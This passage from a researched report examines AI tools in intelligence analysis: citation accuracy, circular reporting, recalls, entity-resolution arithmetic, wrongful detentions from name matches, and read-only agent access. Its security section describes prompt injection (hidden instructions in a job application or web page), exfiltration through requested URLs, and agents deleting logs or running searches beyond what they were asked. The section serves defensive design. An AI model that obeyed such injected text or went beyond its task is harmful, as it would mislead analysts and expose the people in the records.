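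For *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Nature Communications, 2025), Wu, Wu and colleagues put 800 medical questions to seven language models. An automated system split the answers into statements and checked whether the cited sources supported them, covering about 58,000 pairs of statement and source. Depending on the model, between 50 and 90 per cent of answers were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 per cent of individual statements lacked support. Doctors independently assessed some of the material, and their judgments backed up the results.

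For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. In 31 per cent of about 3,000 answers, the journalists found serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions.

These rates do not transfer directly to an intelligence tool. Newer models have replaced those in both studies, and a model that works from a fixed set of reports has an easier task than one that searches the open web. Medical and news sources are also easier to read than a fragmentary intercept. An agency could measure its own rate by having analysts take a random sample of claims from its tool's drafts and mark whether each cited passage supports the claim fully, partly or not at all. It should also count uncited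 claims, because otherwise a tool could score better by citing less.

A cited passage can fully support a claim that is still false, for example if the human source lied about the valves.

### Two citations with one origin

Circular reporting occurs when information seems to come from independent sources but goes back to one. The birth year in the Novak case could be an example. If the data broker took "1979" from the press article about the professor and added it to the invoice, the tool would treat the matching years as evidence that the invoice concerned the professor, even though both came from the article.

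With a provenance record, a program can trace each citation to its origin and count origins instead of documents, so two endnotes that lead to the same interview count once. The program must also identify text it has generated. If an agency stores AI summaries alongside raw reports, the program may later retrieve a summary and cite it as confirmation of the original report. A developer can prevent this by marking every derived text and leaving it out of the count.

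The chain of sources often breaks where information enters the agency. Newspapers do not always credit the outlet they copied, and foreign services protect the identity of their sources. Under ICD 206, an endnote may identify a foreign service only by country, so if reports from two allied countries come from the same person, no American software could discover this from the endnotes. Analysts can still write "independence unknown" in the source summary statement, and a tool should do the same when it cannot trace two reports to separate origins.

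### Withdrawing a wrong source

Sources sometimes turn out to be wrong after others have used them. In May 2002 the DIA warned that an Iraqi source on mobile biological weapons laboratories was a fabricator. His claims still appeared in a National Intelligence Estimate that October and in Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the UN Security Council in February 2003, as a presidential commission found in 2005.

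Later that year the first Director of National Intelligence issued common procedures for withdrawing reports. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Standards and Procedures for Revised or Recalled Intelligence Products* (2020) replaced those procedures. An agency that seriously doubts a product's accuracy, source or judgments issues a "substantive recall" to everyone who received it, explaining the reason and what they should do. Other agencies must be able to identify quickly which of their own products repeat or build on the recalled one, and must promptly notify their readers. ODNI's *Revision Recall* provides a machine-readable format for these notices.

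To find the affected products, an agency needs to know what each conclusion depended on. Friedman and colleagues built a prototype that traces these dependencies. They extended PROV-O with an ontology called DIVE (Dynamic Information Validation and Explanation), which lets people and programs record how confident they are in an item of information, whether one item is evidence for or against another, which of two items they prefer, and whether a set of items fits together.

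For each conclusion, the prototype computes "environments". An environment is a set of sources, programs and steps that together are enough to support the conclusion. If someone withdraws a set of items R, the conclusion stands only if at least one environment E contains none of them (E ∩ R = ∅).

Friedman and colleagues demonstrated this with the claim that a cargo ship, the Lady Ada, had been in the United States. Three sources supported it: the ship's own position signals, an invented shipping news service and an invented Twitter post. When a user withdraws the position signals, the other two still support the claim. If the user also withdraws the program that picks names out of text, the claim loses its remaining support, because that program had processed both texts. Reports from separate sources can therefore be wrong for the same reason if the same software processed them.

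The claim that Professor Novak bought the valves has only one environment, which contains the source's report, the press article, the invoice and the matching step. If any of these is withdrawn, the claim is no longer supported. An ordinary search for products that cite the invoice might miss the claim, because an analyst could reasonably cite only the source's report for the purchase and the press article for the professorship, and leave out the invoice that connected them.

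When a user gives a source a low confidence score, the prototype can also recalculate the scores of everything that depends on it, using the minimum, maximum or average wherever several items combine. These rules can give very different results, and averaging is a poor one when a claim needs every item to be right. Suppose the analyst gives the source's report 0.6, the press article 0.9 and the match between the two men 0.2. The average is about 0.57, which makes the claim look slightly more likely than not, while the minimum is 0.2. If the scores are probabilities, the three errors are independent and the claim needs all three items to be right, the result is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 0.11.

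Friedman and colleagues did not test the prototype on users. They also assume that every program logs its work accurately, completely and in suitable detail, and warn that the results could otherwise mislead. If the matching program in the Novak case kept no log, the prototype would show the claim as still supported after the invoice was withdrawn.

### What analysts do with a colleague's history

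Analytic provenance is the history of the steps an analyst and a tool took, which can include hundreds of searches and clicks. In *The Influence of Visual Provenance Representations on Strategies in a Collaborative Hand-off*, Block, Esmaeili and colleagues tested how different ways of showing this history affect a person who takes over an investigation.

In one experiment, students had 30 minutes to search 103 invented documents, 16 of them relevant, and find out whether arms traders had spread a disease. Everyone received a note from an earlier analyst, played by a researcher, who had opened 15 documents and reached a partly correct conclusion. One group got only the note. A coverage group also saw which countries the analyst had read about and how thoroughly. A history group saw the note and the analyst's searches and highlighted passages in order, divided into 11 segments. After exclusions,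 each group had 12 people, mostly computing students, who rated their own analytic ability at about 3 out of 10.

The researchers had expected the history to encourage people to check the earlier work, and the coverage view to send them to new topics. The written conclusions did not differ systematically in accuracy, detail or recognition of the earlier analyst's mistakes. But the history group opened a median of 28.5 documents, compared with 41.5 for the group with only the note, and a significantly smaller share of what they read was new. They also sounded less sure of their answers in interviews, where nine of the 12 hedged, compared with seven of the 24 people in the other two groups. Confidence varied significantly across the three groups, but follow-up tests did not show which groups differed.

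The earlier analyst was partly wrong, so less confidence was not necessarily a bad result. The narrower reading is more worrying if an agency wants a second opinion. A reviewer who follows the tool's path through the Novak case would open the same three reports and might never search for another Jan Novak in Vienna. It may be better for her to assess the evidence before she sees the history. An auditor reconstructing what happened, however, needs the full sequence from the start.

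In *From Data Dump to Digestible Chunks*, Block, Honeycutt and colleagues (2024) tried to make that sequence easier to read. Their program divides a session into segments, describes each one briefly on a card, and adds a summary of the whole session. They applied it to five sets of activity logs, some of them classified, and showed the results to people who had worked as analysts for the US Department of Defense. The reviewers thought the cards conveyed the key events, but wanted clearer justifications and more control over which patterns the program highlighted.

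Activity logs alone can't meet the request for justifications. A log can show that an analyst searched for "Novak Vienna" and then closed the press article, but not whether she rejected the article or took a break. She has to write down the reason herself, and the researchers note that stopping to write notes distracts people from analysis.

### Why AI labels disappear

When an analyst copies a sentence out of a report, the copy does not include the AI notice that ICD 505 requires. It also omits any notice in the file's metadata, the hidden information stored with a document, because copying text usually takes only the characters and perhaps their formatting.

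A developer can put a watermark into the wording of a text. As the model writes, the program slightly favours certain words according to a secret key, and a detector later checks whether those words occur more often than expected by chance. Detection needs a fairly long text. If half of all possible words are favoured at each point, a detector that flagged any run of eight favoured words would wrongly flag about one in 256 human sentences as long as the eight-word Novak sentence. Names and technical terms also weaken the watermark because they leave the model little choice of words. Rewriting or translating the text removes much of the watermark.

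If an analyst puts the Novak sentence into her own words, the claim still comes from the tool, even though a person wrote the text. A label describing the text as AI-generated would arguably be false, but a record attached to the claim would still be correct. That record could include the cited passages, the model and its version, the prompt and the name of the person who edited the result.

Agencies already have a format for part of this. ODNI's *Source Citations* specifies how to store source references so that software can read them, partly to make it easier to trace judgments back to the information behind them. Its latest public release is from May 2022, two and a half years before ODNI's detailed rules on citing AI. This metadata is lost unless each program recognises it and passes it on, and it disappears when someone prints the page or reads a line aloud in a briefing. A short visible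 identifier next to the claim is more durable, because a reader can use it to look up the full record even from a printed page. It would still be lost if someone copied only the eight words about Professor Novak.

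## Why should a tool never merge two people or organisations without saying so?

The citations in the Novak sentence all lead to genuine reports, but the sentence is still wrong if the three reports concern different men. Such a false merge puts an innocent professor under suspicion and ends the search for the real buyer, because the analyst thinks she has found him. Merging organisations can also erase a fact the analyst needs. If a tool merges a parent company with its subsidiary because they have similar names and the same address, the graph no longer shows that one owns the other.

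### From millions of records to one entity

Ten million records form about 50 trillion pairs, far too many to compare in detail, so a program first narrows the candidates, usually with an index. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) describes the index used by OpenSanctions, an organisation that combines sanctions lists, company registers and other public records. The index picks out pairs that share fragments of a name or an identifier such as a passport or telephone number. Pairs with nothing in common in the index are dropped. If one of two records spells Novak in Cyrillic letters and the index cannot convert them, no analyst will see that the records might belong together.

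Next, the program compares the remaining pairs field by field. It can check whether two passport numbers are identical, but names need a more tolerant test, such as counting how many letters must change to turn one spelling into the other. The program combines the results into a score and links the two records if the score passes a threshold. Finally, it groups the linked records into entities.

Many programs still follow a theory, published by the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter in 1969, that uses two thresholds. The program links pairs of records that score above the upper threshold and separates pairs that score below the lower one, while a person examines those in between. A tool with a single threshold decides the doubtful cases without human review.

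### The arithmetic of a common name

In Fellegi and Sunter's method, each field has a probability m of agreeing when both records concern the same person, and a probability u of agreeing when they concern different people. Agreement adds log2(m/u) to the score, and disagreement adds log2((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative. Each additional point doubles the odds of a match.

The following values for the Novak case are invented:

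| Field | m | u | m/u | Weight, log2(m/u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.95 | 0.001 | 950 | 9.9 |
| City | 0.9 | 0.05 | 18 | 4.2 |
| Birth year | 0.95 | 0.02 | 47.5 | 5.6 |

The values of m are below 1 because clerks misspell names and people move house. We also assume that exactly one of ten million people is the man on the invoice, and that the fields are independent of each other.

The invoice and the human source's report agree on name and city, which multiplies the odds that they refer to the same man by 950 × 18, or 17,100. But the odds started at about one to ten million, so they end at about 0.0017 to one, and the match is only about 0.17 per cent likely. Counting people gives the same answer, because among ten million people about 500 would share the name and the city by chance (10,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.05), and at most one of them is the right man.

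If the source had also given 1979 as the buyer's birth year, the odds would increase by another factor of 47.5 and the probability would reach about 7.5 per cent, but about ten strangers would still fit the description.

The likelihood of a match depends as much on the size of the starting pool as on the fields compared. If the analyst had a list of 1,000 customers and knew that the man on the invoice was one of them, agreement on name and city would make the match about 94 per cent likely. If all those customers lived in Vienna, the city would not help distinguish them, and the likelihood would drop to about 49 per cent. An analyst therefore cannot interpret a score unless the tool also shows which pool it assumed.

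Fields in real records are seldom independent either. Novak is probably a more common name in Vienna than in most cities, so a matching city is weaker evidence that two Novaks are the same person than the table indicates.

### How the invoice joins two strangers

With the same invented values, the three pairs of reports come out as follows:

| Pair | Fields that agree | Score | Probability of a match |
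|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice and source's report | Name, city | 14.1 | 0.17% |
| Invoice and press article | Name, birth year | 15.5 | 0.45% |
| Source's report and press article | Name | 9.9 | 0.01% |

A developer who looked only at scores might set the threshold at 14. The program would then link the invoice to each of the other two reports. The match between the source's report and the press article would score below the threshold, but the program would still put them in the same entity because both are linked to the invoice. If the two links are independent, the chance that both are right is about one in 130,000.

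Records with missing fields are especially dangerous because a blank field cannot conflict with anything. A tool can match a Novak record with no birth year to both a Novak born in 1979 and one born in 1991, and so merge the two, although comparing them directly would have revealed the conflict.

Developers can prevent such chains by requiring every pair in a group to pass the threshold. The program would then keep the source's report and the press article apart, and someone would have to decide which of them, if either, belongs with the invoice. But this rule also breaks up correct groups when the records contain little information. Smith and colleagues found that the typical record in the OpenSanctions data has only five fields filled in.

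One merge can also cause others. When an OpenSanctions analyst joins two records of a politician, the program automatically joins the records that connect each of them to the same office. About a third of the 755,540 pairs in Smith and colleagues' dataset come from these automatic merges.

### Would a language model match better?

Smith and colleagues tested nine language models against the statistical matcher that OpenSanctions used in production, which combined 18 measures, such as similarity of names and agreement of dates. Each system had to decide whether two records concerned the same entity, and the researchers compared the answers with those of OpenSanctions' analysts.

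The main result was an F1 score, which combines the share of proposed matches that are right with the share of true matches that the program finds. The old matcher scored 91.3 per cent and the best model, GPT-4o, scored 99.0 per cent. A smaller model that an agency could run on its own computers scored 98.2 per cent. These figures are less impressive than they look because 77 per cent of the pairs were true matches, so a program that answered "same" every time would have scored 87.0 per cent.

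For silent merges, it is more useful to know how often a program joins two different entities. The researchers' error counts imply these approximate rates:

| Matcher | Different entities wrongly joined | True matches missed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSanctions' matcher | 62% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 6% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3% | 8% |

OpenSanctions sets its matcher to accept weak matches on purpose, because analysts check the candidates afterwards. The same setting would be disastrous in a tool that merged without asking. The language models do much better, but GPT-4o would still join about one in 26 pairs of different entities. (These are hard pairs, since the index has already removed the easy ones.)

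One hard pair is two men named Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. They have different identity numbers, different fathers and addresses in different cities. The old matcher gave them a match score of 0.98 out of 1.

Smith and colleagues told the models to look for conflicts, ignore missing fields and answer "same" unless they found proof of a difference. In an intelligence tool, these instructions could wrongly merge people. None of the three Novak pairs contains a conflict, because the press article gives no city and the source gives no birth year, so a model that followed the instructions would merge all three. Assuming a match makes sense when three quarters of the pairs are true matches, but not in a search through ten million people.

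The models also failed to link some records that belonged together, either because the names were in different alphabets or because a date or identity number contained a small error. Some of the comparisons between models are uncertain because the researchers tested GPT-5.2 Pro on only 800 pairs. The models may also have seen some of these public records in training, an advantage they would not have with secret reports.

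*Match, Compare, or Select?*, a 2025 study by Wang, Chen and colleagues, suggests asking the model to choose the right record from a list of candidates. Models generally did better this way than when they judged each pair separately. Listing five Jan Novaks in Vienna at least gives the model evidence that the invoice may not belong to the first one. The list must include "none of these", or the model has to pick a man even when the right one is missing.

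### The mistaken detention of Khaled el-Masri

On 31 December 2003 Khaled el-Masri, a German citizen of Lebanese descent, took a bus from Ulm to Skopje. Macedonian border police doubted that his recently issued passport was genuine and took him in for questioning. According to a Council of Europe inquiry quoted in the European Court of Human Rights' *El-Masri v. the Former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia* (2012), Macedonia's intelligence service sent his description to the CIA, which replied that he had contacts with terrorist movements. Macedonian agents held him in a hotel for 23 days. The CIA then flew him to a secret prison in Afghanistan and kept him there for four months.

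A name match played a part from early on. The CIA Inspector General's *The Rendition and Detention of German Citizen Khalid al-Masri* (2007) cites an officer in the unit that hunted Osama bin Laden. The officer recalled that colleagues at first took el-Masri for a man who used the alias Khalid al-Masri. The report redacts that man's real name. An alias is weak evidence of identity, and this one was weaker than most because al-Masri means "the Egyptian" and is a common surname.

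El-Masri's name resembled a suspect's, but the border police also had doubts about his passport, and the CIA relied on a supposed connection to an al-Qaeda operative in Sudan, which the CIA Inspector General later called tenuous and circumstantial. Bennett's *El-Masri Awarded Damages by ECHR* describes the case as confusion with a similarly named suspect. DW oversimplifies by attributing the arrest "only" to the shared name.

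Officers then made a series of decisions without settling who he was:

- The cable approving his transfer said that the CIA would continue trying to verify his true identity.
- The bin Laden unit decided against handing him to the US military. One reason was that the military would have no grounds to hold him until someone established his identity, and might release him within hours.
- The president had authorised the CIA to detain people who posed a continuing serious threat or were planning terrorist acts. The cable claimed only that el-Masri knew useful information about others.
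- CIA experts did not examine his passport until early March 2004, after an officer found it in an unopened box on a colleague's desk. It was genuine.

Officers at the prison had concluded by early February that he was not a terrorist, and they pressed headquarters for a decision. The two officers most responsible for his detention insisted that they knew he was "bad". In mid-March headquarters accepted that it had no grounds to hold him. Officials then argued for more than two months about how to send him home, and released him at the end of May.

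The Inspector General concluded in July 2007 that El-Masri's detention was unjustified, but found no evidence of physical abuse. That October, the CIA admitted to the Senate Intelligence Committee that it had detained an innocent man, according to Common Dreams (2014). The Strasbourg court disagreed with the Inspector General about his treatment, finding that it amounted to torture. It also found that the US and Macedonian authorities had effectively made him disappear, according to *El-Masri v. Macedonia* by the Open Society Justice Initiative, whose lawyers represented him. The court ordered Macedonia to pay him 60,000 euros.

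El-Masri's name put him at risk, but people decided to keep him in prison. Nothing in these records suggests that software merged two files, and a more accurate matcher would not have helped much, since the officers already knew the match was unconfirmed. A tool could have shown "identity not verified" wherever his name appeared and blocked approvals until someone entered the result of a passport check. Officers this determined might have found a way around these controls, but doing so would have left a record.

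The Senate Intelligence Committee's study of CIA detention describes a case in which the CIA detained the wrong man because of a matching name. Gul Rahman, an Afghan, had applied for work at a US military base. The CIA detained him in March 2004 because he shared his name with a man it suspected of targeting American forces. While he was in custody, the CIA intercepted the real target talking to associates. DNA tests later confirmed the mistake, after the CIA had kept him in solitary confinement for about a month.

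### Storing a match as a proposal

A safer design starts with original records that no merge can overwrite. The merged entity is only a list of pointers to them.

The tool then stores each match as a proposal. For the invoice and the press article, it would show that the name and birth year agree, that the article gives no city, and that no field conflicts. It would also show the probability of 0.45 per cent, the pool of ten million people on which it is based, and the program and version that calculated it. Few analysts who saw this proposal would accept that the two documents concern the same man. The proposal should also list other candidates, because seeing four more Jan Novaks born in 1979 would warn an analyst more effectively than a probability.

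Approval depends on what could happen if the match is wrong. An agency might set three levels in advance:

1. In one analyst's private search, the tool may show possible matches side by side without asking anyone.
2. Before the tool joins records in a graph that colleagues use, a named analyst has to approve the match.
3. Before the match supports finished intelligence, a watchlist entry or action against someone, a second person has to confirm it with evidence other than the name, such as a passport number.

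These levels are a design practice, and they help only if the people who approve matches have time to look at them.

Undoing a merge means correcting everything the tool built on it, as well as separating the records. While the three Novaks were one entity, the tool may have added the professor's publications, drawn a link between his university and the valve dealer, and drafted two reports. The tool must therefore store a pointer from each added fact to the original record it came with. When an analyst rejects the match, the tool can then return the publications to the professor, delete the link, mark the drafts as unreliable and alert everyone who received them. It must also record the rejection, or it will propose the same match the next night.

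People have to correct some effects of a wrong merge by hand. If an analyst wrote "travels often to Brno" on the merged entity, no program can tell which Novak she meant. Another agency may have copied the entity into its own database, which will stay wrong unless someone sends the correction and someone there applies it. El-Masri was released about ten weeks after the CIA recognised its error.

### What existing products do

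OpenSanctions follows much of this design. Its analysts compare two records side by side, with their sources, and may look for further evidence before they decide. The system logs each judgment, including judgments that two records concern different entities, and analysts can revisit them when new evidence arrives.

The three best-known commercial suppliers in this field also claim to preserve the original records, but they differ in who makes the merge.

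Senzing sells entity resolution software that developers build into other programs. The software joins records automatically. According to its documentation, it reconsiders earlier decisions when new records arrive, distinguishes resolved entities from possible matches, and can list the steps it took to assemble an entity. An analyst can see that list only if her program's developer has made it visible.

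i2 makes Analyst's Notebook, a widely used program for link charts. Analysts can search for likely duplicates and decide for themselves whether to merge them. The company's server software can also merge records during a data import when they carry the same "correlation identifier", a code that the organisation's own staff define. According to i2's documentation, the server separates the records again if the identifier changes. A badly chosen identifier, such as name plus city, could therefore merge thousands of people overnight before any analyst opened a chart.

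Palantir has described merging in Gotham, its platform for intelligence and defence customers, as an action that an analyst takes and can later reverse.

These are the companies' own accounts, and the same product can behave very differently across agencies, depending on its settings. "Reversible" may also mean only that the records can be separated again, while drafts and alerts based on the merge remain unchanged. A buyer could test this in an afternoon by merging the three Novak reports, attaching the professor's publications, drafting a report and sharing it with a colleague. She could then undo the merge and check which of its effects remain.

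### The harm of keeping records apart

Too much caution about merging records can also endanger lives. In November 2009 the father of Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab warned the US embassy in Nigeria about his son. A White House review found in January 2010 that the State Department at first believed the son had no valid US visa because someone had misspelled his name. A search for the misspelled name had failed to link the warning to the visa he held. On Christmas Day 2009 he tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit. The review blamed wider failures to connect information the government already held, so correct spelling alone might not have stopped him.

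The OpenSanctions data suggest that such splits are common. In Smith and colleagues' dataset, 82 per cent of the true matches link records from different sources, so someone who consulted only one source would not have found them. More than 12,000 true matches link records that give entirely different countries. A tool that treated every conflict as proof that two records describe different people or organisations would miss all of these, and people who want to avoid detection have good reason to create conflicts.

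People cannot review every possible match. If an agency took in 100,000 records a day and each had three possible matches, checking them at one minute each would take 5,000 hours a day, or 625 people working eight-hour shifts.

A ban on silent merges still allows automatic ones. When two records share a passport number, a name and a date of birth, a program can join them at once, as long as it shows the analyst what it did and can undo it. For weaker matches, the tool can draw a "possibly the same" link. A search for either Novak then brings up both, but their records stay separate, so the other man's valves are not attributed to the professor. Such a link between the misspelled name and the visa would have given someone enough reason to take a second look at Abdulmutallab. Reviewers can concentrate on the matches that would support a report or an action, which are far fewer than 300,000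 a day.

This compromise also has drawbacks. If every common name carries forty "possible" links, analysts will learn to ignore them, and a proposal that waits months for a reviewer has the same effect as a refusal. An agency therefore has to count both false matches and missed matches. It could check samples of approved, rejected and unreviewed matches, and adjust its thresholds when either error becomes too frequent.

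The problem is harder when the analyst isn't cleared to see one of the records. Telling her that the invoice matches a protected source's report may reveal that the source exists, but merging the records without telling her makes her rely on evidence she cannot see. The tool can send the proposed merge to someone cleared for both records and keep the records separate on her screen until that person decides. Sometimes even the fact that a decision is pending will be secret. She will then keep working with two Novaks, and the agency has to accept that she may miss a connection a colleague already knows about.

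## What does read-only access to data protect, and what does it not?

A tool needs somewhere to store the matches it proposes, separate from the original records. Agencies can set up two storage areas for this. The evidence store holds the original reports, which the tool can search and read but not alter, delete or send. The workspace holds what the tool produces, such as extracted names, proposed links and drafts.

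In the Novak case, the tool reads the invoice, the source's report and the press article in the evidence store, then writes "possibly the same man" in the workspace, with pointers to the three documents. The analyst can see this link, but it doesn't appear in her colleagues' searches until a named person approves it. If she rejects it, nobody has to repair the documents.

### How software enforces the limit

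Most databases give each program an account with its own permissions. In SQL, the language most programs use to work with databases, the SELECT command reads data, while INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE change it. An administrator can limit the tool's account to SELECT. If the model outputs a DELETE command, the database rejects it, whatever led the model to produce it. The administrator also has to check the functions stored in the database, because a SELECT command can sometimes call one that changes data.

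The connector, the program that links the model to a data source, can further limit what the model can do. If it accepts any SQL command, the account's permissions are the only limit. If it offers only "search reports", "open report" and "propose link", the model has no command for deleting anything. The Model Context Protocol, which the DIA plans to use for some older datasets, lets developers label a function as read-only, but the label is only a hint, and the function may still change data.

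Versioned copies allow for legitimate changes. When a case officer corrects the source's report, the store adds a second version and keeps the first, so the proposed link still points to the text the tool read. Versions alone are a weaker safeguard than read-only access, because an agent with permission to write could save a false second version, and analysts would rely on it until someone compared the two.

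Read-only limits must also cover tags and search indexes, since a tool that can change these can, without changing a report's text, make it impossible to find. Some program must still be able to delete data, because ODNI's *Intelligence Community Data Management* (ICD 504) requires agencies to follow the rules on how long they may keep data about US persons (citizens, green-card holders and some organisations). A separate maintenance program can delete this data, and it must also delete any copies in the workspace.

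A developer could instead write "never change or delete a report" in the model's instructions. The model would usually comply, but the instruction is only text in its input, so it cannot block a forbidden command if the model issues one.

### What the limit protects

Read-only access keeps the evidence intact for later review. If the tool could edit records, it might fill in the blank birth year in the source's report with "1979", taken from the invoice. An auditor would then find that the two records agree on the year, and would not see the blank that revealed the tool's mistake.

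Read-only access also makes errors easier to reverse, because the analyst can discard the false link and the draft about Professor Novak while they are still in the workspace.

Finally, read-only access limits the damage a faulty or misled agent can do. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by cyber security agencies from all the Five Eyes countries, describes a hypothetical agent that installs software updates and whose owner has given it broad write access. A malicious insider asks it to apply an update and tidy up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

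The request can also come from a document, if the document contains text that a model mistakes for instructions. This problem is known as prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job application with hidden instructions for a screening model to approve the candidate.

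In SQL injection, an older weakness, an attacker enters a command in a web form and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model receives both as one stream of text, so David C thinks developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely. They can mark documents as data, train models to give priority to the developer's instructions, or filter suspicious phrases, but an attacker can always rephrase the attack.

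Intelligence agencies are especially exposed because they collect documents from people who want to deceive them. Someone who expected an agency to read a web page about Professor Novak could hide text in it. Read-only access protects the records but not the tool's account of them, so the hidden text could not make the tool delete the invoice, but it could still lead the tool to leave the invoice out of its summary.

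David C recommends using ordinary program code outside the model to limit what the system can do. He also passes on a rule from other developers that when a model processes material from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Applied strictly, this rule would make the Novak comparison impossible, because a tool that had read a stranger's web page would lose access to the secret report.

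A developer could avoid this by having a separate program, with no access to anything else, read the page and pass on only a name, a city and a birth year. A four-digit year field can't hold an instruction, but a name field could hold a short one, so the developer should limit its length and permitted characters. The main tool would not receive the rest of the article, including details that might distinguish the professor from the buyer.

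### What reading can disclose

A tool that reads a report puts a copy of it in the model's input, and perhaps in the agent's memory and logs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that these accumulated data attract attackers. Under ICD 505, ODNI requires AI to run on systems approved for the classification of the data it handles. This prevents some obvious leaks, but an approved system can still show the report to a cleared colleague who has no need to see it.

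Reading data on the internet also sends information out. If the tool looks up Jan Novak in an online company register, the register's operator learns that someone is interested in him. Hidden text could lead an agent to request a web address that contains a sentence from the secret report, and the website's owner would then receive that sentence. An agency can reduce this risk by downloading public records in bulk and letting the tool search only the local copy.

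Combining records can reveal something that no single record contains. The source's report might describe a delivery without identifying who was present. If the invoice lists three people who signed for the valves, a tool that reads both can narrow the source down to those three. ODNI tells officials who classify AI and its output to consider "classification by compilation", which means items can be more sensitive together than apart.

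An office could not review every combination of datasets in advance, because even ten datasets allow 1,013 combinations of two or more. It would be more practical to open only the datasets each task needs. An analyst investigating valve purchases would get shipping and company records, but not medical or travel data unless she could explain why she needed it.

### When the search is the intrusion

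A search can intrude on someone's privacy without changing any records. The main US dispute over such searches concerns Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which is unrelated to section 702 of S. 4615. The FISA provision lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad, with nearly 350,000 targets a year. Agencies also obtain calls, texts and emails from Americans in touch with those targets, and officials can search the collected communications for an American's information without showing a court probable cause.

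Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection could continue until the court's annual authorisation ran out, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). In November, Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) reported that two senior Democrats, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, were pushing for renewal before the new Congress.

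Lawmakers who want reform argue that the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches calls for a warrant before officials search for an American's messages. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, told Congress in January 2026 that requiring a separate warrant for information the government had already collected would be a mistake. His argument is strongest when an official looks up one name in an urgent case. It is weaker for software that can search thousands of names and combine the results, because that resembles the police analysis that Germany's constitutional court restricted.

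An agent makes these searches harder to control because it can choose them itself. If it finds an email from Jan Novak to an engineer in Ohio, it may search for the engineer next, although the analyst asked only about Novak. Read-only access would not prevent that search. It would probably count as a query under FISA, which defines a query as the use of search terms to retrieve stored communications and does not require a person to type them.

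Under ICD 505, the intelligence community's chief AI officer must issue guidance on AI that analyses US persons' information or may produce it. Agencies must follow this guidance, but the Attorney General's guidelines take priority if the two conflict.

### Clearance, purpose and volume

A tool should apply the user's own clearance to every search. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Access Control* specifies how software can compare the attributes of data with those of a user and reach a yes-or-no decision. If the source's report is secret and restricted to one programme, the rule might be:

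access = (clearance is secret or higher) AND (user belongs to the programme)

When an agent requests a report for an analyst, the developer can require that the agent may read the report and that the task requires it, in addition to checking the analyst's own permission. An agent with wide permissions then cannot retrieve a report that the analyst could not open herself. Security specialists use the term "confused deputy" for a program tricked into misusing its greater privileges.

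The tool must check the analyst's permissions before the model receives any text. If it retrieves everything and filters only the final answer, that answer may still reveal restricted information in different words. The tool should also repeat the check for each request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn against checking permissions only when an agent starts, because the agent may keep using a permission that no longer applies. For example, when an analyst leaves a programme, their agent should no longer be able to read its reports.

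Stating a purpose helps with searches that a user's clearance allows but the task does not justify. FISA already provides for written statements about the FBI's searches for US persons. The *Foreign Intelligence Accountability Act*, a House bill, would send these statements to ODNI's civil liberties officer every month. In April 2026 the House passed a proposal that would also have required attorneys to approve targeted searches for Americans' information. According to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026), the proposal had no chance in the Senate because Republicans had attached an unrelated ban on a government digital currency.

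An analyst using an AI tool should write the purpose herself. A language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any search, so a purpose the agent supplies would be worth little. The tool could then compare each search with her purpose and hold the search on the engineer in Ohio until she explains his relevance.

Limiting how many reports an agent can read reduces the harm when other controls fail. An agent that reads 100 reports a minute gets through 60,000 in ten hours. An analyst who reads 100 a day would need 600 working days to read as many. If the agency sets a limit of 500 reports per task, a misled agent can disclose far less before someone notices. The limit must cover all the agents working for the same person, or ten of them could read 5,000. With a low limit, though, an agent might stop before it reaches the report that clears Professor Novak. A volume limit also wouldn't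 prevent a single search for one person's medical history.

### Which of these measures are binding?

| Measure | Status in the United States |
|---|---|
| Written statements about FBI searches for US persons in Section 702 data | Law |
| Protection of US persons' data | Law, executive order and Attorney General's guidelines, which ICD 504 tells agencies to follow |
| AI only on systems approved for the data's classification | Binding policy in ICD 505 |
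| Separate identity for each agent, minimum permissions, a check on each request | Guidance from the Five Eyes cyber agencies |
| Human approval before an agent deletes critical records or sends data off the network | Guidance from the Five Eyes cyber agencies |
| User's clearance applied to an agent's searches | Access rules are binding; building them into each search is engineering practice |
| Read-only evidence store and separate workspace | Engineering practice |
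| Stated purpose for other searches, limit on the number of reports per task | Engineering practice, though the Five Eyes guidance suggests rate limits |

A separate identity matters because an agent that uses the analyst's login inherits all her permissions, and investigators cannot easily distinguish its actions from hers. The Five Eyes guidance recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic keys, keeping a register of approved agents, and preventing agents from changing their own permissions.

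The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the US government, has not finished its work on agent identity and authorization. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlined a possible project in February and drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In November, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still invited comments. NIST is also preparing security controls for single agents and groups of agents. Its standards do not automatically bind national security systems, and the review of agents' access in section 703 of S. 4615 is only a proposal.

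### Agents that file, task and send

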